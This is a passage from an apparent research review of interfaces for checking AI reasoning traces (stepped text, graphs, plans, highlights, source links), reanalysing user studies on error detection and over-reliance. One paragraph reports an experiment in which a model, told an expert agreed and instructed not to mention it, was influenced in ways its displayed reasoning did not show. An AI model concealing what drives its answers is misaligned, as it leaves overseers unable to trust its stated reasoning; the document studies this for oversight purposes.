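The scores do put limits on the hit rate, because:

accuracy = 0.9 × hit rate + 0.1 × share of correct solutions that students accept

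Students with plain text caught 71% of errors if they accepted every correct solution, and 82% if they accepted none. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph. Students therefore caught more errors with the graph, but the graph may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say that nine correct solutions to match the nine types of error would have made the test too long and tiring. They could instead have shown each student five correct and five flawed solutions, and varied the types of error between students.

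Localization is stronger evidence, because general suspicion does not help students identify which step contains the error. The solutions had four to seven steps, so random guesses would have been right only 14% to 25% of the time. It is unclear whether the localization scores include errors that students missed. If they don't, students located at most about 54% of all errors with plain text and at least 62% with each interactive format, so the interactive formats still did better.

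The paper also gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, localization and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful, since the averages differed by less than seven seconds and the times within each group had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. The separate tests against plain text still favour the interactive formats, but for stepped text the p-values of 0.047 for accuracy and 0.045 for localization are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

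When Zhou and colleagues looked at each type of error separately, they found no significant differences between formats, which they take as a sign that the benefit is general. But each student saw only one error of each type, so the study had too little data to show which errors an interactive format helps people catch.

The study also can't show which features helped, because no group used an interactive format with one of its features removed. Even the summary of key numbers could account for much of the improvement. Students did rate the features individually. Seeing one step at a time got neutral or positive ratings from 97% of those with the graph, 82% of those with stepped text and 57% of those with pseudo-code, although the pseudo-code display did not hide the other steps. Colour coding got neutral or positive ratings from 74% to 85%, depending on the format.

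### The experiment by Lim and colleagues

Lim and colleagues compared six formats by giving GPT-5 different instructions for solving the same problems:

- **Direct answer.** The model receives the question with no request for reasoning.
- **Plain chain of thought.** The model receives the instruction to "think step by step".
- **Self-consistency.** The model solves the problem several times and takes the most common answer.
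- **Plan-and-solve.** The model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-most.** The model splits the problem into subproblems and solves them in order.
- **Buffer of thoughts.** The model finds a general template for similar problems and applies it to this one.

The problems covered school arithmetic, questions about facts in a supplied text, and logic. In the error-detection task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some of which contained injected errors. At the end of the study, the participants chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

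| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Errors noticed | Faulty step named, if the person named a step | Faulty step named, out of all flawed traces | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 of 50 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
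| Plan-and-solve | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-most | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of thoughts | 7 of 50 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

(Self-consistency has more judgements because people judged several solutions separately.)

People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, but they were much better at naming the faulty step in a plain chain of thought than in plan-and-solve. Lim and colleagues calculate accuracy at naming the step only from cases in which the person named one. Counting all flawed traces lowers accuracy to 88% for chain of thought and 50% for plan-and-solve, but the gap remains. If people were equally accurate with both formats, a gap as large as the one Lim and colleagues report would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the judgements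 were independent.

The difference in false alarms is much less certain. Two of 26 responses were false alarms with plain chain of thought, and five of 26 with plan-and-solve. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 42% of the time. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the trace was correct, so some of these people may have been unsure rather than wrong.

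Even the localization result depends on few examples. Lim and colleagues injected errors into both formats for only six problems, three in arithmetic and three in logic. Several people judged each flawed trace, but with only six per format, one confusing trace could have lowered a format's score considerably. This may have happened with plan-and-solve. Participants who named a step also chose the type of error, and none of the 12 who found the faulty step in plan-and-solve chose the intended type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain of thought.

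The structure of plan-and-solve could also explain its low score. If a plan assigns the wrong quantity to a step, the execution repeats the mistake. A reader may then identify the line with the wrong calculation in the execution, even though the error was injected into the plan. That reader understands the problem well enough to reject the answer, but the study would count the reader as failing to locate the error.

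Seeing one problem in six formats probably made the task easier than checking a new answer. After two or three traces, participants would have had a good idea of the solution and could compare the next trace with it. This may be why they noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format. Showing the formats in random order makes the comparison between them fairer, but the results don't show how well people would check a single unfamiliar trace.

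The traces were also only about four steps long. A plan adds text to a solution that the reader can already take in at a glance. In a trace of several hundred steps, a plan might save enough searching to justify the extra text.

Plan-and-solve was the most popular format by only two votes, and the preferred format varied by purpose. Plain chain of thought got the most votes for making incorrect steps easy to detect, and least-to-most got the most for helping people evaluate a solution critically (16 of 50 votes each). Participants' opinions were therefore not simply the reverse of their performance.

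In another part of the study, participants looked for changes of approach in a trace. They identified a change in 64% of cases with buffer of thoughts, 60% with plan-and-solve and 58% with plain chain of thought. But they agreed less about which step mattered most when the format had more structure. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement was 0.30 for plain chain of thought, 0.26 for plan-and-solve, 0.19 for least-to-most and 0.11 for buffer of thoughts. So a format can make the stages of a solution easier to see without making it clearer which step to check.

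Participants also said they would rely most on a plain chain of thought, with an average rating of 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plan-and-solve. The traces in this part had no injected errors, so the ratings don't measure whether people would have trusted a wrong answer less, although Lim and colleagues treat this as a result about trust calibration.

### Plans and subproblems in other tasks

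People may trust a plan even when it has a serious flaw. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a repair. The assistant showed a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they did not trust a flawed plan to lead to the right outcome.

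These figures make people look more gullible than they were, because some flawed plans worked. The plan for paying off a credit card led to the right result at least 72% of the time, so trusting it was often reasonable. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions in one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, 80% to 89% of people trusted the plan, and none of them got the right result.

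Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. On average, their edits slightly improved the currency plan but made all three sound plans worse.

Showing subproblems can increase over-reliance too. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people used Wikipedia passages to judge ten claims before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI split each claim into three smaller ones and gave the right final verdict on seven of the ten. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw the smaller claims and the AI's answer to each.

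People who saw the list were less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. Their relative self-reliance was 47%, compared with 73% for those who saw only the verdict. In one case, the AI rejected a true claim about the hotel company Belmond because it had misjudged two of the claim's three parts. A third of the verdict-only group judged the claim correctly, compared with 15% of those who also saw the list. Seeing the AI reject specific parts may have made its wrong verdict more convincing.

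A third group judged the smaller claims themselves before seeing the AI's answers. Their relative self-reliance was 65%, so doing this seems to have offset much of the harm from the list. But it did not improve overall accuracy, which was 66%, compared with 71% for people who saw only the verdict.

Structured displays can also make people feel more in control without clearly helping them catch errors. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), 18 people with data analysis experience used three AI tools: an ordinary chat, a tool that worked one step at a time, and a tool that separated the analysis into assumptions, a plan and code. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. For example, when asked to find the highest-rated Nivea products, it left out some of the company's sub-brands.

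Participants felt significantly more in control with both structured tools than with the chat. In 36 tasks with each tool, they said they had finished while an error remained 13 times with the chat, ten times with the tool that separated the analysis into phases, and eight times with the step-by-step tool. These differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement, but feeling more in control is not good evidence of one.

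### Running the steps as a program

An interface can also turn the steps into real code and run them. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about tables this way:

1. A model writes a plan in ordinary language, with one simple operation per step.
2. It turns each step into a database command.
3. Software runs the commands in order, passing the result of each to the next.
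4. The display shows each step with the table, highlighting the rows, columns and cells that the command used.

Here the displayed steps produce the answer, whereas an ordinary trace may not reflect how the model reached it. If a command fails, however, a model answers the question directly, which happened in about 3% of cases on one test and 14% on another.

Running the code eliminates arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes in the plan. In the library problem, software would run `school = total / 3` without an error and return 40. The reader would still have to notice that the line uses the wrong quantity.

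Nguyen and colleagues had 32 computer science students predict the system's answers from its explanations. The students were right 93% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for explanations from three other systems. Predicting a system's answers is a proxy task, like the one in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The students chose which type of explanation to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

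Nguyen and colleagues used only AI models to judge whether answers were right. They removed parts of the system one at a time and had one of these models judge answers each time. It was right 76.7% of the time with the full system, 68.0% without the plan in ordinary language, and 64.2% when a model, rather than database commands, carried out the steps. Allowing more than one condition per step made almost no difference. These results may not apply to people, but the same method can be used to find out which parts of a display are useful.

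### Separating controls, colour and rewriting

The findings of Zhou and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues on plain reasoning can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues started with the same solution for every format and mostly changed how students moved through it. Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to the model, so it wrote different text for each format. They acknowledge that these differences in text may explain part of their results. A plain chain of thought could therefore be the easiest text to check, and buttons and colours could make it easier still.

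Rewriting is not necessarily harmful. Students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues did well with pseudo-code, which Lim and colleagues did not test. But the students also had colours, a summary and a separate panel for the problem, so the pseudo-code itself may have helped, made no difference or held them back.

To separate these effects, researchers could take one set of traces and vary three features independently:

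- **Controls:** all the steps at once, or one at a time with buttons.
- **Colour:** a consistent colour for each quantity, or black text.
- **Wording:** the original chain of thought, or pseudo-code with the same quantities and operations.

Including or leaving out each of the three features gives eight versions. All of them would show the problem beside the trace, and either all or none would have a summary. With 240 participants, only 30 would see each version, but each feature would be present for 120 people and absent for the other 120. A study of plans by He and colleagues used a smaller design of this kind, in which people could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

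Half the traces should be correct, and the flawed ones should include some of the model's own mistakes. People would also need to compare each rewritten trace with the original to check that the rewriting had not removed or moved the error. Researchers could add plan-and-solve and least-to-most wording, using longer traces in which an overview might help.

This experiment could also show whether the features work well together. Colour may be most useful when the reader can see a quantity in two steps at once. In the library problem, a display that hides step 3 also hides the green 90, so the reader can tell that the blue 120 in step 4 is wrong only from the words in the problem.

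## Tree and graph views

A display that shows one step at a time can hide an earlier step the reader needs for comparison. Tree and graph views draw the steps as boxes, called nodes, and join related ones with lines or arrows, called edges. A reader can follow an answer back to the steps it depends on and ignore the others. In an experiment with 204 people, a graph helped people reject wrong answers to word puzzles but made them worse at judging answers to picture puzzles.

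### What nodes and edges can mean

A node usually stands for one step of the trace, but it can also stand for a topic or a single claim. The meaning of edges varies more, so two graphs that look alike can represent different things.

| An edge from A to B can mean | Example from the library problem |
|---|---|
| B comes after A | From step 3 to step 4 |
| B uses A as a premise | From "120 books in total" to "a quarter of 120 is 30" |
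| A supports B or counts against it | "A third of 90 is 30" counts against "the school borrows 40" |
| B is one of several ways to continue from A | After step 3, one branch divides 120 by 3 and another divides 90 |
| B is a subtopic of A | "The loan to the school" under "Books for the main hall" |

In a tree, every node except the first has exactly one parent. This suits topics and alternatives, but not dependence between steps, because a step often depends on several earlier ones. Step 5 of the library trace subtracts the result of step 4 from the result of step 3, so it needs two parents.

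Some research schemes use several types of edge. *ReasoningFlow*, by Lee and colleagues, has 14, including edges from a premise to its result, from a plan to the step that carries it out, and from a statement to a later correction. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has five (inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection and repetition) and scores each edge's strength.

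Correction edges would help readers track which steps the model has replaced, but a correction doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. In the study by Lee and colleagues, an automated judge rated 64% of the steps that models explicitly corrected as right, compared with 84% of the corrections.

A graph can also prevent some false alarms. In a proof by contradiction, the model deliberately assumes something false and shows that it leads to an impossible result. A reader who opens the trace in the middle may mistake the assumption for an error. An edge linking the assumption to the step that rejects it would make its purpose clear.

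### How a model extracts the edges

The simplest way to produce a tree or graph view is to have the model mark the structure as it writes, with tags that a program can read. A reasoning model's own trace has no such tags, so a second model has to infer the connections between steps afterwards.

A model usually identifies the links between steps one step at a time. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a model list the earlier steps that a given step directly relies on. The list must contain everything needed to check the step, and the problem counts as step 0. A model then checks each step using only its listed premises. Lee and colleagues also ask about one node at a time, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A trace with 456 nodes has more than 100,000 pairs.

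People can draw these edges consistently. Two people who independently marked the same traces for Lee and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The best model was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.646, which combines the share of its edges that were right with the share of the true edges it found. If those shares were equal, about a third of its edges were wrong and it missed about a third of the true ones. Some of these errors were wrong labels on edges between the right nodes, which may matter less to a reader. The model scored 0.869 when the researchers corrected 30 of its graphs by hand and compared the originals with the corrected versions, but this score may be too high because people who start from a model's draft may leave doubtful edges in place.

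### The library trace as a graph

As a dependency graph, the six steps of the library trace look like this:

- Step 1 (the plan) supplies no numbers to the other steps.
- Step 2 (120 books) depends on the problem.
- Step 3 (90 books remain) depends on the problem and step 2.
- Step 4 (40 books go to the school) depends on the problem and step 2.
- Step 5 (50 books are left) depends on steps 3 and 4.
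- Step 6 (5 shelves) depends on the problem and step 5.

A reader checking that 90 books remain after the children's room gets its share needs only the problem and steps 2 and 3, and can skip the other four steps. To check step 4, the reader needs the problem and step 2. The lack of an edge from step 3 to step 4 is also a clue to the error, because the school borrows a third of "the remaining books" and the model works out how many remain in step 3.

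To check the final answer, the reader can skip only step 1, because all the other steps lead to step 6. The reader can skip more when a trace contains detours. Suppose the model also calculates that the children's room needs 3 shelves. That step depends on step 3, but no other step depends on it, so a mistake in it could not affect the answer.

Such harmless mistakes seem to be common. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the faulty steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one. A display that faded the unconnected steps could therefore let readers ignore most errors. But if an edge were missing, the display could also fade an error that affects the answer, and Lee and colleagues relied on a model to find both the errors and the edges.

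Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested whether models need the unconnected steps by deleting them and having five models answer two sets of problems again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of the ten combinations of model and problem set. This suggests that readers can usually skip these steps too, although some individual answers may have changed without affecting overall accuracy.

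### ReasonGraph, Hippo and Vis-CoT

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a website that draws the output of six prompting methods, including plain chain of thought. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, which turns a DeepSeek-R1 trace into a tree of topics. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws a chain of thought as a graph that the user can correct.

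| | ReasonGraph | Hippo | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the edges | Order or alternative branches, depending on the method | Topic and subtopic | Order, in an ordinary chain of thought |
| What users can do | Zoom and export | Add, edit, delete, regenerate and collapse nodes | Flag steps, remove them and add new ones |
| Evaluation | Reliability, speed and informal feedback | Ratings from 16 people | Accuracy of answers, time and ratings, with 24 people |

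ReasonGraph's trees show alternatives that the model considered. In one method, the model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the path with the highest total is selected. For a question about how a journalist could become a book editor, one path through freelance work scored 1.8 and another through further study scored 2.2. Because the model assigns the scores, a highlighted path shows which option the model preferred and isn't independent evidence that the option is right. The software could read nearly all correctly tagged output, and about 90% of users managed without help. The paper reports no test of its claim that ReasonGraph improves error detection.

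Hippo uses GPT-4o to sort the trace into topics. Nodes appear one at a time, and the system pauses to prompt the user for information when the trace depends on their circumstances, such as their travel budget. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the related nodes.

The 16 participants used Hippo for one moral dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, and an editable plain-text trace for another. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated Hippo higher for making sense of the topics (6.44 vs. 5.19) and for awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 vs. 4.69). They also felt more confident about their decision with Hippo (6.06 vs. 5.06). These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the study could not show whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven participants said they read the final response more cautiously with Hippo, and seven said they read it less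 cautiously.

People also made little use of the controls unless Hippo prompted them for input. Nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three people did so afterwards. One participant left the nodes alone because the content "made a lot of sense", although a convincing mistake would also seem to make sense.

Vis-CoT lets users flag a step as doubtful, prune a step and everything that follows from it, or graft on a step of their own, from which the model then continues. In one example, the model had to count the legs on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens. It correctly reached 98, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step, which also removed the final total of 100 and left 98 as the answer.

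This worked well because the mistake came at the end. The edges in an ordinary Vis-CoT graph only join each step to the next, so pruning removes all later steps, whether or not they depend on the one the user rejects. If the model had mentioned the farmer's legs in its third step, pruning would have deleted most of the sound calculation too. If the edges showed which steps depend on which, the system could remove only the mistaken step and those that rely on it.

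### Better answers after editing

People reached more correct final answers with Vis-CoT than when they could only accept the model's solution or ask for a new one. Accuracy was 91.7% versus 74.8% on school arithmetic, 94.1% versus 79.5% on yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and 92.0% versus 68.0% on planning tasks. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

These figures measure how well the person and the model solved problems together, not how well people detected errors. Someone who can do school arithmetic might solve the problem alone and then add the solution to the graph. Someone else might remove a step on a vague suspicion and get a right answer because the model happened to do better on its second attempt. Others might find the error but be unable to fix it. Pather and colleagues did not report how many errors people noticed or how often they removed correct steps. They also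 had no group working without the model, so people's own ability could account for much of the gain.

The experiment also cannot show that the graph itself helped, because the comparison group could not edit anything. People might have done just as well with the same tools in a numbered list. Hippo's comparison was fairer because the text could also be edited, but it measured only opinions.

To separate these effects, researchers could ask people to judge the answer and name any faulty step before the editing tools appear. After people edit the trace, researchers could score the final answer separately. Half the traces should be correct, because editing can make correct traces worse, as it did with the sound plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

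### The Graphionale experiment

Students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues did well with a graph, but it also had colours and step controls. The best evidence on graphs and reliance comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a system called Graphionale with 204 participants. Of these, 107 solved word puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park or putting seven objects in order. The other 97 solved picture puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. About half of each group saw the AI's reasoning as a graph, and the rest saw it as text.

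The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a puzzle and an answer, and had it write an argument map for that answer. Each node held one claim, and edges showed whether a claim supported or counted against another. The model then produced both displays from the same map. The text version had headings and bullet points. In the graph, each node showed a short phrase, and the full sentence appeared when the user pointed at it. Users could also fold and unfold branches.

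Each participant did 15 puzzles, 10 of them hard. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. In 5 of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. The table shows how the graph changed the results compared with text, in percentage points.

| Measure | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-reliance | about +3 | +18.6 |
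| AI's wrong answer replaced with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Overall appropriate reliance | about +3 | −16.5 |

Only the exact figures are statistically significant. Those marked "about" are calculated from the paper's coefficients for how the effect differed between the two kinds of puzzle.

On word puzzles, people who saw the graph accepted fewer wrong answers and corrected more of them. The benefit was larger on hard puzzles, where over-reliance fell by 19.9 points and corrections rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy puzzles, but only one of those came with wrong reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about easy puzzles in general.

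The graph made little difference to overall appropriate reliance on word puzzles because two thirds of the AI's answers were right. If the small rise in under-reliance is real, the graph would improve overall appropriate reliance only when more than about 15% of answers are wrong. It could still be worth using with a model that makes fewer errors than that if missed errors would do serious harm.

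On both easy and hard picture puzzles, the graph made people reject more of the AI's right answers and correct fewer of its wrong ones.

The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between individual puzzles. Everyone working on the same kind of puzzle saw the same few wrong arguments, so one or two unusual arguments could have influenced the results. Another set of puzzles might produce a larger or smaller effect.

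### Ratings and effortful thinking

People's ratings went the opposite way from their performance. For word puzzles, people who saw the graph were 0.76 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who saw text, and they found the reasoning more demanding. For picture puzzles, people who saw the graph were 0.74 points more satisfied and 0.99 points more engaged, but again found it more demanding. Each person saw only one format, so these are differences between groups of people who never compared the two.

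The low ratings for word puzzles may be partly because the graph helped people notice more of the AI's mistakes, which would give them good reason to be less satisfied with the AI. In the word-puzzle group, 23% of people said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI's reasoning was accurate. One complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic".

Wang and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, by having them rate statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The graph reduced over-reliance on the AI in word puzzles by 19.5 points among participants who scored high, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low. Wang and colleagues conclude that a graph helps only people who are willing to work through it.

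Greater suspicion of the AI could also explain part of the result. Across the whole study, people who enjoyed effortful thinking showed a larger drop in over-reliance with the graph than others did, but also a larger rise in under-reliance. The graph's effect on overall appropriate reliance did not vary significantly with this trait. People who enjoyed effortful thinking may have become more willing to reject the AI's answers in general, as well as better at spotting wrong ones. On picture puzzles, both groups did worse with the graph.

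### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal as a mismatch between the graph and the task. On this account, a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. For a word puzzle, each node in the graph is an inference that the reader can check against the nodes leading to it. In a picture puzzle, the evidence is in the shapes, so the reader has to translate between the picture and statements about it while also following the graph. Some participants asked for highlights on the picture itself, which fits this explanation.

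But the text version also described the pictures in words, and 27% of the people who saw it asked for visual overlays too. The mismatch is therefore a better explanation of why verbal reasoning is a poor aid for picture puzzles than of why a graph is worse than text.

One possible reason is that the graph showed only a short phrase at each node, and readers had to point at the node to see the full sentence. Both versions contained the same information, but the exact size or shade of a shape can decide the answer to a picture puzzle. People spent 28 seconds on each picture puzzle with the graph and 37 seconds with text, so they may have read the short phrases without checking the full sentences.

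Wang and colleagues interpret the shorter time differently. They suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, which made flawed reasoning more believable. If so, over-reliance should have risen clearly. It seemed to rise, but the larger and more certain change was that people rejected right answers more often. If the display had simply made the AI more convincing, they would have rejected right answers less often.

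Before the experiment, the researchers also examined the AI's arguments and found that invented or false evidence was especially common in picture puzzles, while wrong conclusions from valid evidence were most common in word puzzles. A graph of inferences may help people spot a bad inference but be of little help with a false premise, in either kind of puzzle. An experiment could test this by putting both kinds of error into both kinds of puzzle.

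Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to argument maps and well-defined puzzles, and for visual tasks they suggest marking the reasoning directly on the picture. Their conclusion is also limited for reasoning traces because the argument maps were made from a question and a chosen answer, not from a trace, so they resemble explanations that a model writes after the answer is known. The maps also left out the abandoned attempts and repeated checks that make real traces hard to follow.

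### Clutter in long traces

Graphs become hard to read well before they reach the size of a real trace. Wang and colleagues tested an early, simple version of their design with ten people, most of them research scientists. Several found the diagrams overwhelming, and one suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or at most 20 nodes in total. In Lee and colleagues' data, traces from the model QwQ on competition mathematics averaged 456 nodes. Each node had between 1.3 and 2 incoming edges on average, so a full graph would have roughly 600 to 900 edges. Felder and colleagues dropped a node-and-edge view from ReTrace partly because of crossing lines.

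Merging nodes is one way to remove clutter. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) joins an unbranched run of steps into a single "super-node", and *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) groups fragments of the trace by meaning before drawing edges. In the library trace, steps 5 and 6 could become one node that goes from 90 and 40 books to 5 shelves. A merged node may hide an error inside it, so readers need a way to open it.

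Short labels also save space by leaving out details that users may need to check. Graphionale reduces most claims to a subject, a relation and an object. Step 4 of the library trace might become "school – borrows – 40 books", which omits the division that contains the error.

An interface could instead start with the final answer and show only the steps it directly depends on. For the library problem, the reader would first see steps 5 and 6, then open step 5 to see steps 3 and 4, and so on. Most steps have only one or two parents, so each click would add little to the screen. A reader could check a long trace this way without seeing the whole graph or any steps that don't contribute to the answer. None of these experiments tested such a view.

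### Edges that the model never established

An edge usually shows how another model interpreted the text, though it can look like a fact about how the original model reached its answer. In Hippo, GPT-4o links the answer to the reasoning by judging which passages match in meaning. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these links do not show what caused the answer.

Liu and colleagues measured how closely drawn edges match a model's behaviour. They compared how well the model could predict each step from all the earlier text with how well it could predict the step from only its parents in the graph. For one Qwen model, between 18% and 26% of the total dependence on earlier steps lay outside the drawn edges, depending on the type of problem. This share may be an underestimate, because when a parent and another step contained the same information, the calculation attributed its effect to the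 parent.

For the final answer alone, the share of dependence outside the drawn edges was only 3% to 5%. It rose by two to three percentage points when the researchers told the model that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. A graph of the trace would not show that influence. But dependence outside the edges had no consistent relationship with wrong answers, so users could not rely on this measure to decide which answers to distrust.

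Lee and colleagues found a weaker match with a different method. They hid one step at a time from the model and measured how much its predictions for later steps changed. These measurements predicted the edges in the text no better than linking each step to the ones just before it. Those edges may not reflect how the model works, or the measurements may be too sensitive to the distance between steps. Lee and colleagues also studied much longer traces than Liu and colleagues, which may explain the weaker match.

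A person who only wants to check the argument can still use the graph, as long as each edge shows which earlier result a step uses. A label such as "uses the result of" would be more accurate than "because of", which suggests a cause inside the model.

An edge that makes a flawed argument look correct is more harmful. A model drawing the library graph might connect step 3 to step 4, because a loan from "the remaining books" ought to depend on how many remain. The graph would then match the correct solution and hide the error that the missing edge could have revealed. For arithmetic, a program can guard against this by matching numbers. The 120 in step 4 is the result of step 2, not step 3, so the edge has to come from step 2. This doesn't work when two earlier steps have the same result, or when the reasoning contains no numbers.

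## Linking steps to the material they rest on

An interface can link a reasoning step to something outside the reasoning, such as a phrase in the question, a passage in a report or a screenshot of a web page. The reader can then compare the two instead of judging whether the step sounds plausible. An edge in a graph, by contrast, joins the step to another step, and both may be wrong. Several experiments found that links to outside material make checking faster, but their effect on over-reliance varied. Links to web pages led people to accept fewer wrong answers in one experiment, while highlighted facts led them to accept more in another.

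### How software makes the links, and how they fail

A model can mark the links as it writes, by putting matching tags around a fact in the question and around the words in its answer that use it. Software can also search a document for relevant passages after the model has written its reasoning. When a model works with tools, the software can record every page the model opened and every result it received, but another model, or less often a person, still has to work out which records belong to which claim.

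In the library problem, a link from step 4 to "one third of the remaining books" would help a reader notice that 120 is the wrong number. But if the link covered only "one third", the linked text would match the wording in step 4 and the error would be no easier to see.

Links to outside sources can also fail because the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which popular AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support. A reader can discover this by opening the source, but a missing link is harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows where it should be.

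### Highlighted Chain of Thought

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then write a chain of thought with matching tags. Software turns each pair of tags into a coloured highlight. These highlights connect the solution to the wording of the question, whereas the colours in Zhou and colleagues' experiment followed each quantity through the solution.

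The prompt includes eight examples in which a phrase counts as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. For a new question, the model selects what to highlight, so any fact it misses is not highlighted.

In the user study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them. Students had up to two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

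| Result | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer, right and wrong together | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students worked about a quarter faster with highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Given how much individual scores varied, chance could easily explain the improvement on right answers but probably not the decline on wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of 1.14 with highlights and 1.39 without, so the highlights mainly made students more willing to accept answers and did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

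The scoring may have exaggerated the difference. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower, so this rule may have inflated both the number of errors they caught and their number of false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice because models are usually right. At the rates in the table, highlights would improve overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, then for every 100 answers, users with highlights would reject about five fewer correct ones and accept about one more wrong one. Highlights would then do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer were more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

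Two of the wrong answers that students accepted show that highlights can leave out relevant facts. For one of them, the question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage described three, from 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model highlighted only the first two and answered "2". Both highlights were accurate, but they drew attention away from the third kick.

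In the other case, Arash had ¥90 towards a festival that cost ¥420, and a youth club had agreed to pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and calculated the club's share, ¥84, but did not subtract it, so it answered that Arash still needed ¥330 instead of ¥246. The highlights showed that the numbers came from the question, but not whether the model had used them correctly.

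A display could also mark what the answer leaves out. For example, a simple program could list every number in the passage that doesn't appear in the answer, including the length of the 37-yard kick. The list would also include many irrelevant numbers. None of these experiments tested such a display.

### Web sources beside an answer

Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations for right and wrong answers also tested links to web pages. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from an AI, which got half of them right. Participants saw right and wrong answers in four versions: alone, with an explanation, with three links, and with both.

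| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Showing users sources alone reduced over-reliance by ten percentage points and under-reliance by six. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit when the answer was wrong.

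The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all the linked pages were real and relevant, and generally accurate. A wrong answer could therefore appear beside a page that contradicted it, and 45 participants said they had rejected the AI's answer when this happened. With fake or irrelevant sources, they would not have had that chance and might have found the answer more convincing.

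Even with good sources, people accepted wrong answers (68.2%) nearly as often as right ones (73.4%). The questions were deliberately hard, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, though those who opened sources may already have been more careful. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, perhaps partly because each link led to a whole page rather than the relevant sentence.

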